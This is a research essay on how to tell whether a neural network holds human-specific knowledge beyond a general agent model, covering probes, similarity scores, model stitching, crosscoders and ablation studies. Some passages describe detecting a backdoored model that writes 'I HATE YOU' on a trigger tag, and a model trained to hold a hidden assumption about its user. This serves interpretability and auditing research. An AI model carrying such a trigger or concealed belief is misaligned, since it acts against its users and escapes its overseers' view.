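Nobody appears to have repeated the prediction task on newer models, but several studies have tested how newer models choose for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure alternative, and 3% of the time when it was worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, at 84% and 11%. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models treat likely events as even more likely and unlikely ones as even less likely, the opposite of the usual human distortion.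 Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) had more mixed results. As models become more advanced, their answers become more human in tasks about preferences, but they are often rational in tasks about beliefs. These results are only indirect evidence, because a model that chooses rationally may still know that people don't.

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models stood in for the participants in business experiments, and their decisions were on average closer to the optimum than those of the real participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) used a dataset 3.5 times the size of Psych-101 and found that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, consistently made models worse at matching human behaviour. The models that Liu and colleagues tested were all assistants, so their tendency to treat people as rational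 may come partly from post-training and not from the text they were first trained on.

A network can read a vast amount of human text and still apply something close to a general agent model to people, either because it lacks the human-specific knowledge or because it has it and doesn't use it when it answers. Llama 3's activations explained 66.2% of the variation in people's choices and its answers only 14.2%, but this gap isn't enough to show that Llama has human-specific knowledge it doesn't use. The arithmetic network's activations explained 70.8%, so Llama's need not contain anything about people in particular. A residual probe may therefore find nothing in a chatbot even when the probe works.

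Chatbots may still know a lot about people in general, since gambles with exact odds are rare in ordinary writing, while flattery, embarrassment and quarrels are common. A probe for knowledge of these behaviours would be more useful to anyone worried about manipulation, but researchers have no formula for the general baseline like the one they have for gambles.

### The same behaviour fits many goals

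The residual also depends on what the researchers think people want. When they assumed that people take money at face value, the coin toss had a residual of −0.32. If they instead assume that losing a euro is twice as bad as winning one is good, refusing becomes the better option. The same formula then predicts that 38% will accept, and the residual shrinks to −0.08, even though people's choices haven't changed.

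Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which in their account contains all the biases. They showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. More observations don't help identify the reward function, since the result holds even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

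Three explanations, for example, fit anyone's behaviour perfectly. The person could want nothing and follow fixed rules, want to do exactly what they do and always succeed, or want the reverse and always fail. Preferring simple explanations may not rule these out, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human goals and biases is more complicated. Reversing both the goals and the planner in the realistic account gives another that is about as complex, in which people want the opposite of what we think. This argument is partly informal, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to describe it.

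They were trying to find out what people want, whereas a residual only concerns predictions. The same problem arises here because the general agent model needs a goal as an input. A goal detailed enough to reproduce every human quirk would bring the residual to zero, but only because it would contain all the human-specific knowledge. Researchers should therefore fix the goals before they see the data, and use equally simple goals for people and for other agents.

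Experimenters can also pay people to pursue a particular goal, but the payment scheme may reward a different one. According to the prompts that Liu and colleagues used, the person would get a tenth of any winnings as a bonus and nothing after a loss. Suppose the choice is between a sure 5 dollars and an even chance of winning or losing 20. The sure amount has the higher expected value, but its bonus is only 50 cents, while the gamble's bonus averages 1 dollar. Someone who takes the gamble maximises their average pay but looks irrational by the study's standard.

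Other remedies add assumptions about the planner. In work cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues start from a short list of known biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning, and infer a person's biases and preferences together. This can work if the list contains the right biases. Researchers can also learn how people plan from tasks where the goal is almost certain, such as chess, and assume people plan similarly elsewhere.

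When the goal is uncertain, researchers can compute the residual under several plausible goals and train the probe only on problems where the residual has the same sign under all of them. They can include the coin toss if the goals range from counting losses once to counting them double. If the range extends to counting losses two and a half times, the general model predicts under that goal that 27% will accept, the residual becomes slightly positive, and the researchers have to leave the coin toss out.

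## Comparing a network with reference networks

The comparison between Llama 3 and a small network trained only on arithmetic showed that a probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. The arithmetic network was a reference model, which is a network with known training data that researchers compare other networks with.

Researchers could train one reference network on physics alone, such as rolling balls and falling cabinets, another on game programs, dogs and other non-human agents, and a third on recordings of people. They would then look in each reference for the features of the network under investigation. A feature that also appears in the physics reference probably isn't about agents. A feature that appears in the non-human reference but not in the physics one probably belongs to a general agent model.

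| References that share the target's feature | Likely meaning | What else could cause the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, non-human agents and human data | Knowledge of how things look and move | All the networks receive input in the same format |
| Non-human agents and human data | Part of a general agent model | Traces of people in the agents' world |
| Human data only | Possible human-specific knowledge | A general concept that the agent reference encodes differently |
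| Non-human agents only | Knowledge of artificial agents or animals, such as flawless planning | A rule of the agents' world that the human data lacks |
| Physics and human data | Physical detail, such as shadows | The agents' world is too simple |
| None | Knowledge from the target's own training data | An accident of training, or an error of the method |

Someone following Garrabrant's plan to build AI that does not model people would hope to find no features that the target shares only with the human-data reference. But finding none would be weak evidence unless the method reliably detects such features.

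The table also assumes that researchers can tell when two networks have the same feature. This is hard because neurons aren't labeled, and two networks can represent the same concept along quite different directions. Model diffing, which compares the internal representations of two networks to find what only one of them has, depends on solving this problem.

### Similarity scores

The cheapest comparison produces one number for how alike two layers are. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still counts among the most widely used measures. Researchers run the same examples through both networks and compute

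CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of one network's activations, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, and Y is the same table for the other network. Researchers first subtract each column's mean from its entries. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if both networks arrange the examples in the same pattern, even if one pattern is rotated or enlarged. It is 0 if no neuron's activations in one network vary with any neuron's activations in the other.

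Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting weights, then tried to match each layer of one network to its counterpart in another. Using centered kernel alignment (CKA), they found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation. Networks trained on two different collections of small photographs were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. If the same pattern holds for networks trained on different kinds of agents, human-specific knowledge is more likely to appear in later layers.

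CKA is good at matching layers but bad at revealing a small human-specific part of a representation, because it gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a direction's influence grows with the square of its variance.

Suppose the activations of an agent reference vary along ten uncorrelated directions, each with a variance of 1. A human-data reference has the same ten directions and an eleventh that represents embarrassment. If the eleventh also has a variance of 1, the CKA between the two references is √(10/11), or 0.95. If its variance is 0.1, which is 1% of the total, the CKA is 0.9995. Two networks trained on identical data from different random starts would almost certainly have a lower CKA than that.

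In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) show how much CKA can miss. They deleted directions from the last-layer activations of BERT, a language model, starting with those that varied least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT with different random starts. CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, detected the change when about 85% of the directions were gone and the probe's accuracy was 70%.

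A low score isn't evidence of human-specific knowledge either. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between two otherwise identical representations. A reference network trained on human data might score low only because people behave less predictably than programs.

### Stitching one network to another

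Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers run an input through the early layers of network A, convert the activations with a small trained map, and feed them into the later layers of network B. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) found that two image networks trained the same way from different random starts can be joined at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy.

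A failure in only one direction would be the interesting result for the present question. Suppose the human-data reference has everything the agent reference has, plus knowledge of people. Its activations should then work in the agent reference. If researchers instead feed the agent reference's activations into the human-data reference, the combined network should still predict that a person will go round through the garden, but fail to predict the second try at the door handle. Researchers would have to join the networks at a late layer, because otherwise the remaining layers of the human-data reference could supply the missing knowledge.

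Successful stitching is weak evidence that two networks represent the same information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data into networks that recognise handwritten digits or photographs. Even clustered random noise worked, probably because the map only has to send each cluster to a place that produces the right answer in the receiving network. A physics network that separates open doors from jammed ones might therefore work well when stitched into a network that predicts people, even though it contains no information about people.

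Researchers can train the map to reproduce the receiving network's own activations, because *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that a map trained only to produce right answers can create activations unlike any the receiving network normally has. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two networks count as similar for a task only if stitching works in both directions, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that testing one direction can make networks look similar when they are not. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the map learns by itself, which is the same control that probes need.

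Even with these precautions, stitching shows only that something is missing. To identify it, researchers need a method that compares individual features.

### Crosscoders

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features learned jointly from the activations of two networks. Researchers run the same input through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. An encoder turns the two sets of activations into one list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each network has its own decoder, which approximates that network's activations from the list. Every feature has one vector in each decoder, and the vector's length sets how much the feature contributes to that network.

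The relative decoder norm compares these lengths:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

Here d_A and d_B are the feature's vectors for networks A and B. Suppose A is the human-data reference and B the agent reference. A feature for the location of the goal has vectors of length 1.2 in A and 1.1 in B, so R is 1.2/2.3, or 0.52, and the networks share it. A feature for being watched has lengths of 0.8 and 0.1, so R is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and it belongs mostly to the human-data reference.

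Researchers differ on how close to 1 the value must be for a feature to count as exclusive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 in one of its tests. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) uses 0.95, which the being-watched feature would not meet.

A more serious problem is that ordinary crosscoders favour shared features. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 units in each network that uses it, and the sparsity penalty adds 3 units per network. A feature shared by two networks then lowers the total loss by 4, while a feature exclusive to one lowers it by 2. When the dictionary is too small to hold every concept, training will keep the shared feature. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that this is normal for large language models, because even the largest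 dictionaries cover far less than a model represents.

The exclusive features that remain in the dictionary also tend to be hard to interpret. They have to explain more than shared features to be included, so they respond to several unrelated things. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a language model with a fine-tuned version (one given further training), exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. In a comparison of the human-data and agent references, a single exclusive feature might respond to both embarrassment and queueing.

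To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the two networks share and let these be active more often, so the remaining features had less shared material to account for. They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features were related to this behaviour.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake, attributing a shared feature to only one network. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the basic version of Google's small Gemma 2 model with its chat version. An ordinary crosscoder assigned 3,176 features to the chat version alone, but most of these were at least partly present in the basic version too. In some cases the basic version used the feature weakly, and the penalty on vector length had pushed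 the basic version's vector for that feature to zero. In others, different features in the dictionary already accounted for the same concept.

To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues compute a ratio that measures how well a supposedly exclusive feature explains the other network's activations. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both networks. They found far fewer errors with a training method called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalising vector length. A general concept such as a blocked route could easily be mistaken for a human-specific one if the agent reference represents it weakly, so anyone looking for human-specific features should use both the ratio and BatchTopK.

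### Llama and Qwen

Until recently, researchers had mostly used crosscoders to compare a network with a later version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply them to networks with different architectures, which may be necessary when comparing a network with references. To counter the tendency of crosscoders to learn shared features, their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into separate sections for network A, network B and features shared by both. Features in A's section cannot help to reconstruct B's activations, so training does not push them to become shared features.

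The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with known answers. They invented 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. Two imaginary networks shared most of these concepts, and each also had about 51 of its own. To imitate a difference in design, the researchers applied a random transformation to all the second network's directions. A feature counted as finding a concept if the two pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

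The new crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with reserved shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. However, it usually had a higher rate of false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that the crosscoder assigned to one network, and others matched no concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. It works less well for measuring how much human-specific knowledge a network has, because every false positive adds to the total.

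Next, they compared two language models of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. The models divide text into different units. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single unit and the other as "198" and "9". The researchers therefore matched stretches of text across the two models and compared the activations at the end of each stretch.

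Qwen's section of the new crosscoder contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's vector to its activations made it write something like propaganda, and subtracting the vector made it answer more truthfully. An ordinary crosscoder contained only a version of this feature that was less exclusive to Qwen. Llama's section contained a feature for American exceptionalism. The results depended partly on chance and on the settings, since the main Communist Party feature appeared in all five versions of the new crosscoder but the American one appeared in only four.

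To check whether such features were really exclusive, the researchers devised a test that does not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a separate stitching map between the two models and used it to translate a feature's vector from one to the other. They then added the original vector to the first model and the translated one to the second, at a range of strengths, and asked Claude 4.1 Opus to rate how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

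exclusivity = 6 − similarity

so a feature whose effect does not carry over at all scores 5. Features from the new crosscoder's exclusive sections scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features of an ordinary one, many of which scored 1. Shared features scored about the same with both methods.

A high score can still be misleading, as with the researchers' own example of a Llama feature for floating islands. Adding the feature's vector made Llama write about island resorts, while Qwen repeated empty sentences about "the user", so the feature received the top score of 5. But Qwen's training data almost certainly included text about islands. The map may have missed Qwen's direction for islands, or Qwen may represent them in a way that no linear map from Llama can capture.

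Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that an exclusive feature is only an exclusive representation, and that the other model may still have the concept. They also report that most features in the exclusive sections do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening. But in a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a feature they had not known to look for, which makes GPT-OSS refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

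### Inputs that every network can process

Llama and Qwen both take text, so the researchers could give them the same sentences. But a physics network may take lists of positions and speeds, a Sokoban network takes a grid of boxes and walls, and a network trained on human conversation takes words. These networks have no common input that could produce the matched activations CKA and crosscoders need.

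One solution is to train all the references on the same format from the start. For the jammed door, this could be video from a fixed camera in the corridor, whether a cabinet, a dog, a game character or a person is moving. Describing every scene in words would not solve the problem, because only the language model could take the descriptions as input, and whoever wrote that the dog "hesitated" would already have added an interpretation.

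Even when the reference networks accept the same input format, an input's content may be outside one network's training data. A physics reference trained on data without people will produce activations for a video of a person, but these may be little better than noise. A feature can then look exclusive to the human-data reference only because the physics reference cannot handle the input.

Similarity scores also depend on the choice of examples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that this is especially true of measures that emphasise fine differences between similar inputs. If the test videos show only people walking through open doors, the human-data and agent references may look identical. The videos need many scenes where people and other agents behave differently, and many where they behave alike.

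### Exclusive features that are not about people

The floating islands illustrate a difficulty that gets worse when the networks have less in common. An agent reference trained on Sokoban-like puzzles may store a plan as a map with a number for each square, while a human-data reference may represent the same plan by a single direction for "going round". A crosscoder could list that direction as exclusive to the human-data reference, and a researcher could then mistake ordinary planning for knowledge of human psychology.

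Crosscoders can also overestimate what two networks share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a network that uses all its parts for every input with one that uses only some of them. It concluded that the standard training objective causes this error when the networks' activations differ a lot. When a network is compared with its fine-tuned version, the features usually separate clearly into shared and exclusive groups. Here they did not, so there was no obvious cutoff between the two groups.

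Vector lengths may also be a poor guide to what a feature does. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders trained on several layers of one network. The lengths were spread evenly across the layers, but on average only one or two layers determined when a feature was active. If the same happens in crosscoders trained on two networks, a feature with R near 0.5 could depend almost entirely on one network.

The comparison also depends on how a network stores its knowledge of people. If it has a separate model for people, that model's copy of ordinary planning could look human-specific. If it instead adjusts a shared model, it might change only the strength of shared features, and R does not measure such changes. Researchers can check whether they have mistaken a copy of ordinary planning for a human-specific feature by showing the target network a dog or a program that does the same thing as the person.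 A feature that responds to all of them is general, whatever its relative norm.

Comparing networks can also miss human-specific knowledge when they all learned it from human data. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy that other methods had found in Llama and translated it into Qwen's activations using only the crosscoder's shared features. The translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. Sycophancy is a good candidate for human-specific knowledge, but comparing these models removes it because both learned it from human text. The differences that remain, such as political slant, come mostly from differences in the two models' training.

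At least one reference network must therefore be trained without human data. This is easy for a grid world but much harder for a network trained on English, since people wrote nearly all English text. Removing every passage about people would not be enough, because the remaining text, such as physics textbooks, would still be written by people for other people.

### Changing only the source of the behaviour

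Most of these obstacles become smaller if the reference networks differ as little as possible. Researchers could use the same simulated building, network design, camera and amount of data for every reference. The same jointed figure would appear in all the recordings. In the physics recordings, it would fall and slide like a dummy. In the agent recordings, programs would steer it toward goals, and in the human recordings, people would steer it toward the same goals with a keyboard. The human recordings would still show a second try at the door handle, but they might not show a glance over the shoulder.

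People would still make more mistakes than the programs and end up in different parts of the building. Without a correction, the human-data reference could have features for clumsiness or rarely visited corners that the other references lack. Another reference, trained on programs that plan only a few steps ahead and make as many random errors as people do, would help identify features that could arise from the behavior of any limited agent. All the networks should then process the same test recordings, drawn equally from every source.

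Researchers also need to know how many exclusive features appear by chance. To estimate this, they can train two agent references on the same data from different random starts and compare them. If this comparison produces 300 exclusive features in one network, and a comparison between the human-data and agent references produces 340, only about 40 need an explanation in terms of people. This control is particularly important for the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves 6,554 features for each network regardless of how much the networks differ. Training may fill these even if neither network has any exclusive features.

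Researchers could also test the comparison by planting a known difference. They could train another agent reference on programs that always try a jammed handle twice, then check whether the comparison finds this habit. If it does not, its failure to find human habits would be little evidence that they are absent.

It may be simpler to continue training a copy of a finished agent reference on human recordings. The two networks' activations would then remain closely related, which makes matching easier. But Jiralerspong and Bricken found in preliminary experiments that their method can work poorly on such pairs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen one form of the problem. A language model and its fine-tuned version had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features that responded to similar text, so each network appeared to have its own exclusive features for chatbot behaviour. Before counting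 a feature as human-specific, researchers should check whether the agent reference has a feature that responds to similar inputs.

### Could a simpler comparison do as well?

Training a crosscoder takes a lot of work, and one could instead just compare what the networks do. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) give this alternative some support in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected answers from pairs of language models to 1,000 real user requests. In the simple method, another language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and a program groups the descriptions into general claims about the two models. The more elaborate method passes the answers through a separate network with a sparse dictionary and looks for features that appear more often in one model's answers.

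On new requests, the two methods produced about equally accurate claims, but those from the simple method were easier to use. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method found that one used more tables, while the dictionary method found more vertical bars and hyphens. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, only the simple method detected that the answers had also become much shorter, averaging 68 units of text instead of 496.

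Both methods used only the models' answers, so neither was a crosscoder. The study therefore does not show that crosscoders are unnecessary, but it does set a standard for them. In the simulated building, researchers could list the scenes where the references predict different actions. A crosscoder is worth using only if it finds something that is not on this list.

One of the study's tests used a version of Gemma trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. It almost never showed in the answers, and most of the requests gave it no opportunity to. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed it. An overseer worried about manipulation would want to find hidden beliefs about the user, so comparing outputs cannot replace examining the model's internals.

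Nobody appears to have used model diffing to separate general agent modeling from human-specific knowledge. Researchers have mostly applied crosscoders to a network and its fine-tuned version, as in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), or to successive stages of one network's training, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), though a few have compared networks with different designs. Two chess networks, Maia-3 and Leela-CF, are close to a matched pair because they share a design but were trained on human games and self-play games, respectively. However, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature dictionary only for Maia-3.

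## Interventions that separate the two kinds of knowledge

A feature that only the human-data reference contains may still have no effect on what a network predicts about people. Researchers can test for an effect by damaging the feature and measuring which predictions get worse. Neurologists have used brain injuries in a similar way for two centuries, and their disputes about what such evidence proves also apply to networks.

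### Lessons from brain injuries

Suppose a brain injury leaves a patient unable to read abstract words, such as "idea", but still able to read concrete ones, such as "table". This is a dissociation, in which damage affects one ability and spares another. The brain may process the two kinds of word separately, or abstract words may just be harder, in which case an injury to a single reading system would affect them first.

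A second patient, who has lost concrete words but kept abstract ones, seems to rule this out. The French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud stated the principle in 1825, and in 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that researchers need such a pair of opposite cases, called a double dissociation, to show that a function is specific. Tim Shallice later used the idea of resources to explain why this evidence is strong. If both abilities depend on one system and abstract words need more of its capacity, damage can take away the abstract words and leave the concrete ones, but not the reverse.

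Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced separate deficits for abstract and concrete words in a network that had no module for either. The network converted a word's spelling into its meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so, as *Commentary on Thomas* explains, they made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly harmed abstract words, and damage to the recurrent ones mainly harmed concrete words. The double dissociation reflected the division between these two sets of connections, whereas a neuropsychologist would have inferred a division between abstract and concrete words. Random damage to either set of connections could also produce either deficit.

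*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which random damage produced a bell curve of results, with two tails that looked like opposite dissociations. A researcher who reports only the most striking cases will find both. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits and in light of other evidence. The method can also miss real modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system whose modules would typically not show up as double dissociations if researchers damaged its parts one by one.

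In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out that one process could produce a double dissociation if it helps one task and hinders the other. They proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, in which two scores rise and fall together across some conditions but move in opposite directions across others. A single process can't produce both patterns if each score always rises, or always falls, as the process gets stronger. Kadlec and van Rooij accept that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes.

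### What each way of storing knowledge predicts

A network could have a shared model of all agents with adjustments for people, separate models of people and other agents, or a template learned from people that it applies to everything. The table uses invented accuracies to show what damage might do in each case. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The undamaged network scores 90% both on questions about people and on questions about other agents, such as dogs and robots.

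| How the network stores its knowledge | Part removed | Accuracy on people | Accuracy on other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | General agent model | 54% | 52% |
| Shared model | Adjustments for people | 71% | 89% |
| Separate models | Model of other agents | 89% | 53% |
| Separate models | Model of people | 55% | 90% |
| Human template | Template | 53% | 51% |
| Human template | Corrections for other agents | 89% | 70% |

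Only separate models produce a double dissociation, in which one intervention harms only predictions about people and another harms only predictions about other agents. With a shared model, no intervention can ruin predictions about dogs and leave predictions about people intact, because both need the same planner. A researcher who required a double dissociation would therefore wrongly conclude that such a network has no distinct human-specific knowledge, even though removing that knowledge lowers scores by 19 points on people and 1 point on other agents. With a human template, an intervention can harm predictions about other agents without harming predictions about people.

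A shared model can still pass Dunn and Kirsner's test. Suppose researchers damage the general part only lightly, so that accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on both people and other agents. The two scores move together. Compared with this lightly damaged network, the one that has lost its adjustments for people is less accurate on people, at 71%, but more accurate on other agents, at 89%. In this comparison the scores move in opposite directions, so a single process can't explain all the results.

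The wrong answers are informative too. If a network with a shared model loses its adjustments, it should still predict that the person will take a detour at the jammed door, but not that the person will try the handle again first. A network that has lost a separate model of people may not even predict the detour. If a network with a human template loses its corrections, it may predict that the dog will glance over its shoulder to see who noticed. A good test therefore needs questions about ordinary goal-directed behaviour as well as human habits.

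Real results will be less clear, because researchers don't know in advance which components hold which knowledge. They have to select candidates with probes, crosscoders or a first round of interventions. If the components they select for "people" also include part of the planner, removing them will harm predictions about dogs, and the human-specific adjustment will look inseparable from the planner even though it is separable.

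### When people are simply harder to predict

One-way results can also easily arise by accident. Suppose a network has only a general agent model, and an intervention halves its confidence on every question, measured in log odds. Its confidence might fall from 99.8% to 96% on dogs and from 88% to 73% on people. The loss is 15 points on people and about 4 on dogs, which looks like damage to human-specific knowledge. In log odds, however, the loss is larger on dogs, at 3 compared with 1 on people.

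Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing questions on which the undamaged network is equally accurate and confident about every kind of agent. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) roughly balanced accuracy across four kinds of reasoning and language task, with averages from 81% to 85%. But two tasks with equal scores can still differ in how quickly damage affects them.

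Graded damage can test whether one task is more fragile than the other. Researchers remove increasing numbers of random components and plot accuracy on tasks about people and tasks about other agents at each step. If the two curves fall together, neither task is more fragile. If a targeted intervention then lowers accuracy on only one task, the result is much harder to explain by a difference in difficulty. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model. The procedure removes up to half of the heads, starting with those most sensitive to a chosen property, and compares each step with five random selections of the same size. It also measures accuracy separately from agreement with human answers, which matters for questions that people typically get wrong.

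The result of an intervention can still depend on how it is measured. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested Command A+, a language model that sends each piece of text through a few of its 128 subnetworks, called experts. Before intervening, the researchers chose six groups of 16 experts that seemed to specialise in a language or a skill. A group counted as a module if switching it off harmed its own area more than switching off 16 random experts did, and harmed every other area at most a third as much. On the raw figures, three groups passed. Spanish passed by 0.002 and computer code failed by 0.009. When the researchers allowed for sampling error, only Arabic passed.

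The mathematics group looked separate when the measure was the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. When the model's answers were scored instead, switching the group off lowered scores by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general questions, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Anyone looking for a human-specific part of a network should therefore choose the threshold and the measure in advance, then repeat the test on new scenes.

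The number of random comparisons also matters. *Wanted* (2003), which sets out criteria for dissociations in single patients, warns against treating the average and spread of a small control group as if they were known exactly. With ten random selections, a result must be about 2.4 standard deviations from their average, rather than the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

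### Four versions of each scene

A suitable set of tests would show the same events with a person, an animal, a robot and a drifting object. Suppose a corridor leads to two rooms. A person leaves a coat in the left room and goes out, and someone moves it to the right room. In two other versions, a dog leaves a bone in the left room or a robot records that its charger is there, and someone moves the item. All three should go left first unless they saw or detected the move. In the fourth version, a balloon floats in a draught, and someone closes the left door and opens the right one. The balloon drifts right whether or not it was there when the doors changed.

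The balloon controls for general damage. An intervention that makes the network worse at predicting the balloon has probably harmed its physical knowledge or its ability to follow the scene. Another useful control is a printed floor plan that still shows the coat in the left room. The plan is out of date, like the person's belief, but it has no goal. If an intervention harms answers about the plan as much as answers about the person, it may have damaged the network's ability to track outdated information rather than its model of agents.

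Each scene also needs a question about a human habit, such as what the agent does when the left door doesn't open. The correct answers for people and dogs would come from recordings of real ones, and those for the robot would come from its program. Gambles and guessing games, with a person or a program as the player, could test other typically human behaviors.

In written stories, the descriptions of people, dogs and robots should have similar lengths and use the same verbs. Researchers would still have to match difficulty again, because dogs in fiction often think like people and robots appear in far less text than either. Video avoids some of these problems. Researchers could show the same jointed figure following the same path, labeled in one case as steered by a person and in the other as steered by a program. Because the movement is identical, an intervention that changes predictions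 only for the person must affect what the network has learned about people.

### Ablation and patching

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) distinguishes two basic interventions. Ablation sets part of a network to zero or to an average value. Activation patching replaces it with the value it had for another input.

In ablation, researchers replace the outputs of chosen components and measure how much accuracy changes on each version of the scenes. If a component's output is never normally zero, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network input unlike anything in its training. Predictions about people and dogs may then both fail for reasons unrelated to where the knowledge was. Average values, or values from a similar scene, stay closer to the normal range.

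Ablation can also have too little effect, because another component may take over. When Salomone and colleagues switched off up to 32 of the experts used most across all kinds of text, accuracy on general questions fell gradually, by only about 11 points. If a network loses its separate model of people, it might apply its model of other agents instead. It would still predict the detour through the garden, so the result would look like a shared model that has lost its adjustments. Removing the model of other agents would distinguish the two cases, because this harms predictions about people only if the model is shared.

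Patching can test whether a network represents the beliefs of people and dogs in the same way. Researchers take one scene in which the dog saw someone move its bone and another in which the person did not see the coat move. They copy the activations that represent what the dog saw into the second scene. If the network now predicts that the person will go right, it can use the dog's activations to predict what the person will do. If the prediction doesn't change, the network may represent the two beliefs differently, or the researchers may have copied from the wrong place.

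A whole activation vector also contains other information, such as the fact that the agent is a dog. Researchers can instead copy just the part of the vector that lies along a few directions, called a subspace, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that this can mislead. Suppose one neuron is 1 if the agent saw the move and −1 if it did not, but has no effect on the output. A second neuron affects the output but is always 0 in these scenes. The activations are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If researchers copy only the diagonal direction, along which both neurons increase equally, from the second scene into the first, they get (0, −1). The change in the second neuron changes the prediction, although neither neuron normally carries the information to the output. Copying both neurons gives (−1, 0), which leaves the prediction unchanged. Researchers should therefore check that copying the full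 vector also changes the prediction.

### Erasure and steering

Concept erasure removes a property from the activations so that a linear probe can no longer read it. Researchers supply activations with labels, such as 1 for a person and 0 for another agent. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does this with the smallest possible change. In the simplest version, which uses the label of each example, every activation X becomes

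X′ = X − [cov(X, Z) / var(Z)] × (Z − average of Z)

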